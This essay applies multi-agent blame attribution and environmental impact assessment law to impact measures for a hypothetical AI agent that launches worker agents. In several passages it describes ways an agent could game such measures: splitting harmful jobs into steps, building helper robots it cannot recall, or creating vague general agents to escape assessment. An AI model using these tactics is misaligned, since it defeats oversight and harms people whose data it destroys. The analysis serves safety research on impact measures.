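Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their "degree of responsibility". These degrees can't be used to divide a loss among agents, because they don't add up to the whole loss. Shares based on the Shapley value, from game theory, do add up to it. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount of the loss that its agreement would prevent if the agents agreed one at a time, in random order, to behave differently.

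In the overdetermined case, A's agreement saves the archive unless all three workers agreed first, which happens in a quarter of the possible orders. A's share is therefore 3/4, or $750,000 of a $1 million loss, and each worker's is 1/12. If the archive instead exists in three copies and each worker deletes one, any of the four agents could have saved it alone, so each has a share of 1/4.

| What happened | A's degree | Each worker's degree | A's Shapley share | Each worker's Shapley share |
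|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker deletes the only copy | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three workers all delete the only copy | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| Three workers each delete one of three copies | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under the Shapley value, a parent can therefore reduce its share by splitting a harmful job into steps that are all necessary, but its degree of responsibility stays at 1 in every row.

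In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic prove that no rule for dividing blame can meet four desirable conditions at once: the blame adds up to the whole loss, equal contributors get equal blame, agents who could not have reduced the loss get none, and no agent gets more blame for performing better.

The Shapley value fails the last condition. In a test on a small grid, one agent steered and a second could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent performed best when it had an accurate model of the first, but that was not when its Shapley blame was lowest. The researchers' own rule did better on this test but leaves part of the loss unassigned, and that part grows as more agents have to change their behavior to improve the result.

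### Computing responsibility among agents

Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) test definitions of cause on agents that react to one another. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink. Under a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because a different choice would have saved the victim if the assassin's choice had stayed the same. But the assassin would have switched drinks. A would be in a similar position if it could protect only one of two archives and a hostile worker deleted the other.

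The researchers propose that an act can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined world. They compared the definitions in a card game between two teams of two, whose players all followed simple rules. They ran 50 games at each of five sizes and looked for the causes of one team's failure to win. At the size where that team made 12 moves, the Halpern–Pearl definition misclassified at least two moves in most games, and the but-for test misclassified at least three. Correcting such errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the scoring method. The researchers searched exhaustively for causes, which is practical only in small games. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to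 reduce the computation.

Later work measures how much of an act's effect comes through each route. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulate a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed treatment, the patient would have had an 82% chance of a successful outcome if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. Of this effect, 54.4% came through the patient's condition and 45.6% through the later actions of the clinician and the AI. If the clinician couldn't be expected to predict the AI's responses, the clinician would get 73.5% of the blame.

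Giving A the same discount for whatever it failed to predict would be far too generous. Nearly all the effect of its launch comes through the workers' choices, so A would be left with almost no blame. What an agent should have predicted therefore matters even more for a parent than for the clinician.

In a test from the same paper, a language model planned the work of two trained actors. The researchers forced one actor to pick up a different object, and the planner changed its instructions in response. Their method gave the planner no share of the effect that ran through the agents, because the planner could not act on the world directly. A parent that acts only through its workers would also get no share when investigators use this method to trace the effects of someone else's act. To assess the parent, they would have to trace the effects of its own instruction.

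Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, compute degrees of responsibility for language models that work together on school mathematics problems. A planner passes each problem to three solvers, an aggregator combines their answers, and a verifier checks the result. To test a suspected cause, they rerun the system without it and see whether the failure goes away. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, so naming only one would have left out a cause.

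The main measure of error is the total difference between the degrees a method reports and the true ones. A language model acting as a judge had an error of 0.589, the Shapley value 0.223, and the version of Audita meant for real use 0.159. The "true" degrees come from Chockler and Halpern's definition combined with a list of each agent's duties. Audita also uses both, so the comparison favours it.

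Du and Chen find an agent culpable only if it was a cause and also broke a duty, because agents can manipulate causes. For example, a hostile worker might delete the archive only if A sends it a routine status request. The request would then be a but-for cause of the loss, with a degree of 1, although A did nothing wrong. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the duties, who was found culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. In the archive example, the finding could depend on whether A had a duty to check who else used the archive.

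## How do environmental assessors count indirect, induced and cumulative effects?

If A has a duty to check who else uses an archive, it must do so before launching the workers. Governments require a similar check, called an environmental impact assessment, before a large road, mine or power station goes ahead. Officials read this study of what the project would do to its surroundings before they decide whether to approve it. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires one for major federal decisions that would significantly affect the environment, including permits for private projects.

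Under NEPA, officials who have properly described a project's harms may still approve it. *After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026) quotes a 1989 Supreme Court ruling that NEPA prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An assessor can therefore include a doubtful effect, explain the doubt and leave officials to decide how much the effect matters. The designer of an impact measure for an AI agent has to decide this in advance, because the score directly affects what the agent does.

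### Direct, indirect and induced effects

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Terminology and Index* (1978) contains the definitions that US agencies used for most of the next 47 years. The Council is a small body that advises the president.

A direct effect happens at the same time and place as the action that causes it. If a highway department builds a road through a wood, the loss of the trees is a direct effect. An indirect effect happens later or further away but is still reasonably foreseeable, meaning likely enough that a careful person would take it into account. For example, rain may wash oil off the new road into a stream and kill fish two miles away.

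Induced effects are a kind of indirect effect. The Council called them "growth inducing" and gave the examples of changes in land use and population, and their effects on air, water and wildlife. If the road makes it practical to commute from the countryside, builders will put up houses there, and the houses will need water. The assessor counts that water even though the highway department builds none of the houses and every buyer makes a free choice. This fits Feinberg's view of predictable later choices.

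The Council counted benefits as well as harms, so a project could have a significant effect even if officials believed it would do good on balance. Turner and colleagues similarly penalize gains as well as losses.

Annex IV of the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), as amended in 2014, has a longer list. A developer has to cover direct, indirect, secondary and cumulative effects, including those that cross borders. The list also divides effects into short-term and long-term, permanent and temporary, and positive and negative. One effect can have several of these labels. The loss of the archive, for example, would be indirect, permanent and negative.

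The developer also has to describe how the environment would probably change without the project, which is close to an inaction baseline. The report must explain how the developer made the forecasts and what the main uncertainties are. An impact measure usually reduces all this to one number.

### Facilities that someone else builds

A project may depend on things that other companies build. For example, a mine may need a railway to carry its ore, and a separate company may build and pay for it. If the assessor looked only at the mine, nobody would count the forest that the railway cuts through.

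The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, has a test for such cases. IFC (2012) treats the railway as an "associated facility" if the project does not fund it and both of these statements are true:

- Nobody would have built or expanded the railway without the mine.
- The mine would not be viable without the railway.

A new rail line that carries only the mine's ore passes both parts of the test. A public line that already runs past the site fails the first part. A new hotel near the mine passes the first part but fails the second, because the mine could operate without it. The mining company might still have to count the hotel, since IFC separately asks clients to consider predictable developments that a project causes.

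This test has an advantage over an indexical measure because it doesn't depend on what the project's owner could make the railway do. It also works for things that make no choices, such as Armstrong's boulder.

The word "viable" can make the test too narrow, though. In Armstrong's world with two buttons, the second robot passes the first part because it would not exist without the parent's plan. But the parent could have reached the blue button alone by walking for 28 turns, so its plan was viable without the second robot, and the test would leave that robot out. A designer could fix this by asking whether the plan would have worked as well without the robot.

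IFC also requires a client to identify risks within the project's area of influence, even when a third party's actions cause them. The client must then address those risks in proportion to its control and influence over the third party. IFC does not count contractors as third parties, because it considers them to be under the client's direct control.

A's workers resemble contractors, so A would have to deal fully with the risks they create. If A launched a worker it couldn't call back, A's assessment would still include the worker's effects, whereas an indexical penalty might not. But A would have to do less about those effects, so this rule could still reward A for giving up control.

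### Adding up the effects

A cumulative effect is the combined effect of a project and other past, present and expected actions. The Council's 1978 definition covered actions by any agency or person, including individually minor actions that can add up to a significant effect.

If a company wants to build a paper mill beside a river, the assessor first chooses what to protect. IFC limits this part of an assessment to effects that scientists or local communities consider important, so the assessor might choose the river's trout, which local people catch.

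The assessor next sets boundaries in space and time. The trout live in the 30 miles below the mill and are most at risk in August, when the river would naturally carry 10 cubic meters of water a second. The mill should last 20 years, so the assessor looks 20 years ahead.

The assessor then lists everyone who takes water from the river, or is expected to, and adds up the amounts:

| User | Water taken (cubic meters a second) | Running total |
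|---|---|---|
| Farms, existing | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Town, existing | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Paper mill | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| New homes for the mill's workers | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Power station, approved | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Irrigation scheme, planned | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Finally, assessors compare the total with a limit. The trout need at least 6 cubic meters a second, so people can take no more than 4. The full list comes to 4.3, which is over the limit.

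The mill seems harmless only if assessors ignore the river's other users. The mill and its workers' homes would take just 5% of the river's natural flow, but that is more than half of what can still be spared after the farms and the town take their share.

Whether the total exceeds the limit depends on which projects the assessor counts. The EU's annex refers to other "existing and/or approved projects". An assessor who followed it strictly would leave out the irrigation scheme, get a total of 3.9 and conclude that the trout were safe. IFC also includes developments that are planned or reasonably well defined, and the 1978 US definition includes any action that is reasonably foreseeable. Under either of these, the assessor would probably add the irrigation scheme, which would put the total over the limit.

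Officials can't tell from the total who should give up water. The trout would have enough if any one of the five users were absent, whether that was the farms, the town, the power station, the irrigation scheme, or the mill with its homes. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's formula. Officials deciding about the mill can refuse it or ask for a smaller one, but they may have no power over the farms.

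The list includes past actions because an assessor who compared the river only with its present state would treat the 3.1 that the farms and the town already take as part of the baseline and not count it. Each new user could then report a small change, and the river could run dry without anyone reporting a large one. Impact measures that use a stepwise inaction baseline have the same problem, because they don't count a worker's earlier deletions.

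Simple addition works for water, but some effects interact. If the mill also released warm water, the warmth would probably do more harm in a shallow river than in a full one. The assessor would then need a model of how trout respond to heat and low flow together.

### An assessment that left out the sum

A very long assessment can still miss cumulative effects. Paterson describes the State Department's 3,600-page assessment, published in 2014, of Keystone XL, a pipeline that would have carried oil from Canada into the United States. In 2018 a federal judge found that the department had failed to analyze cumulative greenhouse gas emissions and ordered it to consider Keystone XL together with another pipeline, Alberta Clipper. The department published a further assessment in 2019.

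The baseline also matters for emissions. The 2014 assessment estimated that extracting, refining and burning the pipeline's oil would release 147 to 168 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year. That total covers all the oil in the pipeline, but the pipeline itself might add less, because companies might have moved some of the same oil by rail without it. The department studied the oil market to estimate how much, so its answer depended on a forecast of how the industry would behave.

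The last step is difficult here too. Biologists can estimate how much water trout need, but assessors have no equivalent limit for the emissions of two pipelines.

### The US repeal

The 1978 definitions no longer bind US agencies. The Council on Environmental Quality wrote them because President Carter had ordered it in 1977 to issue regulations. Paterson notes that the definition of cumulative effects was repealed in 2020 and that the Biden administration later restored it. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's order, and the Council's removal of all its NEPA regulations took effect that April. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the repeal final on January 8, 2026.

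The Council argued that without a president's order it lacked the authority to keep rules that bind other agencies, because NEPA gives it only an advisory role. It expressly did not reconsider whether the rules themselves were good.

The Council received more than 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters. Some critics argued that Congress had accepted the Council's authority by referring to its regulations in later laws. Others predicted that agencies would take different approaches, causing confusion, lawsuits and harm to the environment. The Council replied that those laws only borrowed terms or procedures from its regulations, and that the predicted harms were speculative.

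The Interior Department, whose bureaus manage much of the country's public land, objected to the categories themselves. Its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), published on February 24, calls direct, indirect and cumulative effects "artificial devices" that do not appear in NEPA. Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the department rescinded over 80% of its NEPA regulations. Most of its procedures are now in a handbook.

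Under the handbook, bureaus are to consider effects that are reasonably foreseeable and have a reasonably close causal relationship to the action. Following the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Seven County*, they may also analyze the effects of separate projects but don't have to. The department says this doesn't change which effects the law requires bureaus to consider, and that even the 1978 definition of a cumulative effect was about what the proposed action adds.

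The department is right that an assessor can do without some of the labels. An assessor can count the water used by the new homes beside the mill without deciding whether the homes are an indirect or an induced effect. The "cumulative" label is harder to do without, because no single project causes the water shortage. A bureau that looked only at the effects of the mill could report a 5% reduction in flow and never mention the irrigation scheme.

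The handbook also encourages bureaus to describe what would happen without the project, but doesn't require it. The department reasons that bureaus can instead describe effects as changes to current conditions. This is close to the starting-state baseline in the sushi example.

Speed was another reason for the change. In 2023 Congress set a deadline of two years for a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment. Critics of the new rules pointed to a Council report from January 2025, which showed that full statements were already getting faster:

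| Years | Median time for a full statement | Statements completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 3.5 years | 621 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.1 years | 436 |
| 2021–2024 | 2.4 years | 232 |

The department replied that the median was still over the deadline, and that agencies might have worked faster only because they had fewer statements to write. Both points are fair, but the figures cover entire statements, so we can't use them to work out how much time agencies would save by leaving out cumulative effects.

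Paterson argues that the repeal and the Supreme Court's decision together defeat one of NEPA's purposes, preventing long-term damage that builds up from many actions. Each agency now decides how wide a range of effects to consider, and Paterson expects agencies to choose a narrow one because they are under pressure to approve projects quickly. Under this approach, the required analysis for Keystone XL might have covered little more than the emissions from building the pipeline and pumping the oil, although burning the fuel accounted for about 61% to 79% of total emissions in the department's 2019 assessment.

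Harvard Law School's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately* (2026) lists similar revisions at the departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Energy and Transportation, and at the federal energy regulator. Several of these agencies replaced binding regulations with guidance. States can keep their own rules, and California's transport department, Caltrans, still publishes its *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* because parts of it remain useful for assessments under state law.

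### The storage example

An assessor could sort the effects of A's plan as follows:

| Kind of effect | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | Training the small model uses electricity |
| Indirect | A worker deletes the archive, and the firm that relied on it later fails an audit |
| Induced | Other departments notice the savings and launch clean-up agents of their own |
| Cumulative | Agents at several firms each delete a copy of the same records |

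Direct and indirect effects are hard to tell apart in software. A worker that A launches might delete the archive two seconds later, or a week later on a computer in another country. Under the 1978 rules the distinction would make little difference, because a foreseeable effect counted either way.

The induced effect is easier to overlook because A neither launched nor instructed the other departments' agents. An assessor would still count those agents' effects if A could reasonably have expected the departments to copy its plan.

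The cumulative effect could be the most serious. If ten firms each hold a copy of the same public records, and each has an agent looking for files to delete, every agent can correctly report that nine other copies exist. Each deletion therefore seems low-impact, but if all ten agents go ahead, the records are gone. Armstrong and Levinstein warned of this danger.

A cumulative assessment would require each agent to estimate what the other nine would probably do. The paper mill's assessor could look up building permits and published plans, but A may have no way to find out what agents at other firms will delete.

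### Judging a plan once

An environmental assessor usually has months or years to study a plan. A chooses its next step every few seconds, so it could not get its work done if it fully assessed each one.

US agencies have a partial answer to this problem. They use "categorical exclusions" to exempt routine kinds of action, such as replacing a sign, from long reports. Under the 1978 rules, an agency could exclude a kind of action only if it had no significant effect "individually or cumulatively". The cumulative test matters for an agent that does the same thing many times. If each launch of a worker has a 0.1% chance of destroying something valuable, one launch looks routine, but the chance of at least one such loss over 1,000 independent launches is about 63%.

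Another approach, called tiering, is to assess a whole program first and then write a shorter assessment for each project within it. The firm could assess A's entire clean-up once, including how many workers A may launch and which files they may delete. A would then check only what was new about each launch, such as a folder that outsiders can open.

Someone also has to check the forecasts. NEPA now lets companies applying for permits prepare their own assessments, and some commenters told the Interior Department that this creates a conflict of interest. The department replied that Congress had accepted that risk, and that its bureaus must independently verify the analysis. A would have a similar conflict if it forecast the effects of its own workers, and even an honest forecast would be subject to the optimizer's curse.

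New information can arrive after the decision. Under the Interior Department's handbook, a bureau has to update a full statement if circumstances change significantly, but only while a major federal action "remains to occur". Critics preferred the Council's earlier wording, which covered actions that were "incomplete and ongoing". Under the handbook's wording, if launching the workers is the only decision that needs an assessment, nothing remains to occur once they are running. A would then have no duty to reassess when it learned that another firm used the archive, even if the workers had not reached it yet.

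IFC's approach suits an agent better because it treats assessment as a continuous process, in which the client plans, acts, checks the results and makes corrections. Under this approach, A would keep watching its workers and stop them if the risk changed. IFC's definition of a project can also cover its whole life, including its closure and aftermath. The client remains responsible throughout, so the firm would have to keep checking the small model after A was gone.

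## How far down a chain of consequences must an assessor look?

A new road brings houses, the houses bring a school, and the school brings traffic. Each step is predictable, so requiring assessors to cover whatever is reasonably foreseeable doesn't set a stopping point. When opponents of a project sue because the assessment left something out, judges have to decide whether it should have been included.

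Judges have used four tests: whether a careful person would have foreseen the effect, whether the effect is closely enough connected to the project, whether the official in charge had the power to prevent it, and whether it was inevitable. American judges have relied mostly on closeness and control, most recently in the US Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The UK Supreme Court relied on inevitability in *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024).

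### Frightened neighbors, trucks and a pipeline

In *Metropolitan Edison* (1983), the owner of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania wanted to restart it. The reactor was next to the one that partly melted down in 1979, and people living nearby argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to study the distress a restart would cause them. The Supreme Court disagreed. A restart would create a risk of an accident, and knowing about that risk would distress people, but the Court found this chain too long. It compared the limit to proximate cause in the law of accidents.

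*Public Citizen* (2004) added a test of control. The president had decided to end a ban on Mexican trucking companies operating in the United States. The trucks could not enter until a federal safety agency wrote rules for applications and inspections, so the rules were a but-for cause of the trucks' exhaust fumes. But the agency had no power to overrule the president and keep the trucks out. The Court held that an agency is not a "legally relevant 'cause'" of an effect it has no authority to prevent. The agency therefore had to assess its roadside inspections but not the trucks' fumes.

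The reasoning is that an assessment exists to help someone make a decision, so an agency that cannot refuse the trucks has no use for an estimate of their emissions.

In *Sabal Trail* (2017), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied the same test and reached the opposite result. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had approved pipelines to carry natural gas to power stations in Florida. Because the Commission could have refused the pipelines on environmental grounds, the court held that it should have estimated the greenhouse gas emissions from burning the gas, or explained why it could not.

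### An oil railway in Utah

*Seven County* concerned an 88-mile railway that a group of Utah counties wanted to build to connect the Uinta Basin, a remote area about the size of Maryland, to the national rail network. The basin has large reserves of thick, waxy crude oil, which heated tanker trucks now carry out over mountain passes. About 4 to 11 trains a day would run on the railway, mostly to take oil to refineries in Louisiana, Texas and elsewhere.

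In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, published an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the report itself took up 600 of those pages, and the rest were appendices and replies to comments. The Board studied the railway's effects on wetlands, wildlife and air. It also forecast how many oil wells might follow, and estimated that the extra oil could add between 0.04% and 0.1% to the world's greenhouse gas emissions, of which Sweden produces about 0.1%.

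The Board did not fully analyze the harm that the new wells and busier refineries would do. It said that it regulated neither and that nobody knew which refineries would take the oil. One Board member dissented, arguing that the Board could refuse a railway whose "entire purpose" was to increase oil production. The appeals court that had decided *Sabal Trail* agreed that the Board should have done more, and in 2023 it canceled the approval.

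The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none on May 29, 2025. The federal government and the US Chamber of Commerce had supported the railway's backers (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five justices and Sotomayor for the other three, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning.

One of the majority's two grounds was deference to the agency. An agency must make many judgments about how far to follow a project's effects, and the majority held that courts should accept any choice within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Even if an assessment has a gap, a court need not cancel the approval unless the agency might have decided differently with the missing information.

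The majority's other ground was that NEPA covers only the effects of the project itself. If soil from the railway's embankments washes into a river and harms fish miles away, the Board has to count the harm. But if the railway leads an oil company to drill a well, the Board may leave the well out, even if the well is foreseeable and nobody would have drilled it without the railway. In the majority's view, a separate project breaks the chain of proximate causation. The majority added that the Board had no authority over wells or refineries, so *Public Citizen* led to the same result.

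One of Kavanaugh's examples is a housing development that someone might build near a new highway. Under the 1978 US definitions, such housing was a typical induced effect. An agency may still study it, but a court can no longer order the agency to do so merely because the housing is foreseeable.

The majority allowed that two projects might be so closely related that they are really one, such as a ski resort and a residential development built next door at the same time. An agency then has to decide whether the two form a single project within its authority, and courts should defer to any reasonable answer.

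### Can a predictable project be too remote?

The majority uses "proximate cause" differently from most accident law, where foreseeability is usually a reason to hold the first person liable. A landlord who leaves a building's front door unlocked in a dangerous area can be liable when a burglar attacks a tenant, because the lock is meant to keep burglars out. Feinberg similarly thought that a later act is less likely to break the causal chain if we could have expected it. Under the majority's rule, even a completely predictable oil well breaks the chain because it is a separate project.

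*Metropolitan Edison* gives this only limited support. Sotomayor explained that preventing nuclear accidents is central to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's job, but preventing distress is not. Pollution from an oil well, by contrast, is a harm that environmental assessors usually study.

The majority's strongest argument was about the burden of assessment. An airport may lead to a highway, and a pipeline to a power plant. If an assessment had to cover every such project, opponents could always find one more to sue over. The majority complained that opponents had already used NEPA against wind and solar farms, and that agencies wrote ever longer statements to protect themselves. Its rule lets an assessor stop early, but only by leaving out some effects that everyone expects.

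In 2023 Congress amended NEPA to require a statement on the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the proposed agency action". The words "reasonably foreseeable" can support a broad assessment, and "of the proposed agency action" can support a narrow one. The Board had finished its work under the old wording. The majority wrote that its analysis applied to the amended law too, but did not discuss the new wording.

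Sotomayor thought the majority had relied on policy when precedent was enough. By law, a railway has to carry any cargo a customer reasonably asks it to, including oil. The law also favors approving new railways, and none of the 15 policies the Board had to weigh concerned what people do with the cargo. The Board could therefore neither refuse the railway because of the oil nor limit how much oil it carried. That was enough to decide the case under *Public Citizen*.

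Sotomayor's approach could give a different answer in other cases. Suppose a highway department has the legal power to refuse a road because of the houses it would bring. The majority's rule lets the department ignore the houses because they are a separate project, while Sotomayor's approach would require a defensible reason for treating them as too remote. She noted that the more power an agency has to prevent harm, the greater its duty to consider that harm.

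### An oil well in Surrey

*Finch* began with a plan to pump oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey for 20 years. Surrey County Council first told the developer to assess the climate effects of the oil it would produce. The developer declined and assessed only the greenhouse gases from the well site. The council accepted this and granted permission in 2019. The site was expected to produce about 3.3 million tonnes of crude oil, and burning it would release about 10.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

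Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the permission. The High Court held that emissions from burning the oil did not legally count as effects of the project. The Court of Appeal held that the council could decide whether they did. In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled, three to two, that the council had to assess the emissions.

All five justices rejected the Court of Appeal's answer that each council could decide for itself. Under that answer, two councils could treat identical wells differently and both be right. The majority in *Seven County* took nearly the opposite view from the justices and left such choices to agencies.

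Lord Leggatt, who wrote for the majority in *Finch*, treated the issue as one of causation. Kimblin (2025), in *The Downstream Effects of Finch*, identifies three tests that he considered:

- The burning would not happen without the well, which is the but-for test.
- The well is both necessary and sufficient for the burning.
- The acts that come between the well and the burning are ordinary rather than extraordinary.

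The last test comes from *Empress Car* (1998), in which a stranger opened the tap on a company's diesel tank and the fuel ran into a river. The judges upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution, because such vandalism is an ordinary fact of life.

Both sides agreed that people would inevitably burn the oil, so the well passed all three tests and Lord Leggatt did not have to choose between them. The majority held that refining the oil first did not break the chain, because refining only prepares the oil for the same use.

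The majority also relied on control, but in Finch's favour. According to *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council & others*, a memorandum by her solicitors, Leigh Day, the majority considered the emissions within the developer's control because they could not occur if it left the oil in the ground.

The well's net effect on the climate is less certain. If Horse Hill produced nothing, other oil producers would probably sell a little more. The UK Supreme Court cited research suggesting that each barrel left in the ground reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels. If that range applied to Horse Hill, the 10.6 million tonnes from burning its oil would add a net 2.1 to 6.4 million tonnes to world emissions. An impact measure with an inaction baseline would use the net figure, whereas the assessment at issue in *Finch* had to cover emissions from all the oil.

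### Why steel is different

The High Court judge had worried that if the assessment of an oil well has to count the burning of its oil, the assessment of a steelworks might have to count the fuel used by every car and aircraft made with its steel. Lord Leggatt's majority thought the worry was misplaced. Steel has so many possible uses that nobody could make a meaningful estimate, whereas almost everyone who buys oil wants to burn it.

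The majority also said that an assessor needs evidence that an effect is likely, and can leave out conjecture. It said officials could reasonably decline to attribute a flight's emissions to a factory that makes small aircraft parts, because the factory contributes so little to the flight.

Townsend, in *Making sense of the decision in Finch*, points out that councils must still use judgment within these limits. The majority did not let them decide whether burning oil is an effect of a well, but it required them to assess only effects "capable of meaningful assessment", and reasonable people can disagree about which effects those are. Townsend was the council's lead lawyer, so she had reason to prefer a narrow reading of the ruling. But Kimblin also notes that the majority left open which test applies when an effect is likely but not inevitable.

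Lord Sales dissented, and Lord Richards agreed with him. Lord Sales thought that the national government, not a county council, should decide how the country deals with emissions from burning oil. He also argued that "effects of the project" naturally means effects closely connected with the project, much as the US majority emphasized the "proposed action". He cited an Irish Supreme Court decision about a cheese factory. Objectors in that case wanted to count emissions from the farms that would supply the factory's milk. The court held that effects had to be "intrinsic to the construction and operation of the project".

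The majority replied that national policy can be a reason to approve a well but doesn't excuse officials from finding out what effects the well will have. Surrey's power to refuse permission also matters, because the US Board could not refuse a railway because of its cargo. Sotomayor's reasoning could therefore support the results in both *Seven County* and *Finch*.

In September 2024 Justice Holgate, who had rejected Finch's claim in the High Court, applied *Finch* to a planned coal mine at Whitehaven in northern England. As in *Finch*, the fuel would inevitably be burned, so he did not have to decide which test of causation applies.

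Adeyemi, in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council and Others*, describes a Scottish ruling on two offshore projects, Rosebank and Jackdaw. The court found the official consents unlawful because the assessments had left out the effects of burning the oil and gas. The developers argued that their projects were well advanced, but the court held that the public's interest in lawful decisions and in limiting climate change outweighed the developers' interests.

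### Norway: likely effects and later decisions

The facts in *Finch* were unusually simple because both sides agreed that people would burn the oil. The EFTA Court (2025), which interprets European single-market rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, considered what happens when this is less certain. Norway had approved three oil and gas projects in the North Sea without assessing the emissions from burning what they produced. The projects' estimated total emissions were about 463 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

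The Norwegian government pointed out that industry uses some oil to make products such as chemicals instead of burning it. The EFTA Court replied that an effect only has to be likely, not certain. Developers know roughly how customers use oil, so they can give a range. The court cited an earlier European case about a second railway track, in which the assessment had to cover noise from the extra trains even though nobody could be sure how many would run.

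The government also argued that refineries have their own assessments. The EFTA Court saw no problem with the same emissions appearing in two assessments, because assessments are meant to inform decisions, not to divide responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility also don't need to add up to 1. An impact measure could similarly count the lost archive in both A's score and the worker's. But a court deciding who should pay for the archive would have to avoid charging for the same loss twice.

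The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Norway* (2025) dealt with when a state must assess the climate effects of oil and gas production. In 2016, Norway had granted ten licenses to look for and produce oil and gas in the Barents Sea before anyone had fully assessed those effects. Two environmental groups and six young people complained that this violated their rights. According to *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* (Heri and Jamali, 2025), the court held that a state must at least estimate the emissions from burning the oil, both at home and abroad. But it found no violation, because Norway could make that estimate later. A company that finds oil needs further approval to extract it, which the government can still refuse.

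Heri and Jamali criticize this as a "fix it later" approach. By the time of the later decision, companies have found the oil and are ready to extract it, so refusing is harder. The EFTA Court had called that stage the last chance for the public to object to the emissions. The two rulings are compatible because both require an assessment while officials can still refuse, but the European Court of Human Rights let Norway wait until the last point at which they could.

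### Applying the tests to A

Suppose that A, besides launching its three workers and training the small model, builds a general file-handling agent and shares it with other teams in the firm. The four tests would give these answers about what follows:

| What happens | Foreseeable? | Close enough under *Seven County*? | Could A prevent it? | Inevitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers delete the files A listed | yes | yes | yes | almost |
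| A worker deletes another firm's archive | yes, if A could have learned of the risk | yes | yes | no |
| The small model deletes files next month | yes | unclear | yes, before handing over | almost |
| Other departments copy the plan with their own agents | perhaps | no | only by refusing the job | no |
| Other teams use the general agent to delete files | yes | probably not | yes, before sharing it | no |

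The control test excused the railway board, which could not tell oil companies where to drill or refuse the railway because of what they did. It would not excuse A, which writes each worker's instructions, chooses which folders the worker can open, and can decide not to launch it. On Sotomayor's view that duty grows with power, A would have to look very closely at what its workers might do.

The assessor has to apply this test as of the moment before launch. In Armstrong's examples, a parent robot keeps its penalty low by building a second robot that it can't call back. This would not help under this test, because the parent could have prevented everything the second robot did by not building it. The majority in *Finch* reasoned similarly that a developer controls the burning of oil because it can leave the oil in the ground.

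The ruling in *Public Citizen* depended on legal authority, though, and A may lack such authority. If the firm ordered A to launch exactly three workers and didn't allow it to refuse, A would be like the agency that had to write rules for the trucks. The firm would then have to assess the decision to launch the workers, but A would still have to assess its own choices, such as what to put in the task message.

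The closeness test works well for the workers. They do part of A's task, at the same time and on the same storage system, so they resemble the houses next to the ski resort. The small model is harder to place, since it acts after A has finished and an assessor might leave it out as a separate project. Its deletions seem more like the trains on the railway than like a new oil well, because A creates the model to continue A's own job. The Board had to count the trains that would run for years because they were part of operating the railway.

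An assessor who counted only inevitable effects would leave out the worst harm. A can be almost sure that its workers will delete the files on its list, but each worker has only a 1% chance of destroying something an outsider needs. One worker's risk might not count under the EFTA Court's standard either, because a 1% chance does not make the harm likely. Over 69 independent launches, though, at least one such loss is more likely than not.

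A judge needs a cut-off like this because ruling on whether an assessment was lawful means deciding whether it should have included a given effect. An impact measure can do without one, since it can charge A the expected loss of $10,000 for each worker, however unlikely the harm. A cut-off is still useful for deciding what is worth estimating. If a forecast would cost more than it could save by changing A's decision, A can reasonably skip it, much as US agencies may decide what to study by how useful the information would be.

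A knows what a worker built only to delete old backups will do, just as an oil producer knows how its oil will be used. The general agent is like steel, which has many uses, because one team may use it to sort photographs and another to delete contracts. The company that trained A's base model is also like a steelmaker, and knows even less about what any one customer will do.

If general agents were exempt, though, A would have a reason to build them instead of specialized ones. It could give a worker broad powers and a vague purpose, then say that nobody could estimate the effects. Such a worker would probably be more dangerous than one with a narrow task. The EFTA Court's solution of giving a range works better than an exemption. If A expects 5 to 20 teams to use the general agent for deleting files, and each team's use has an expected loss of $10,000, the estimated loss is $50,000 to $200,000.

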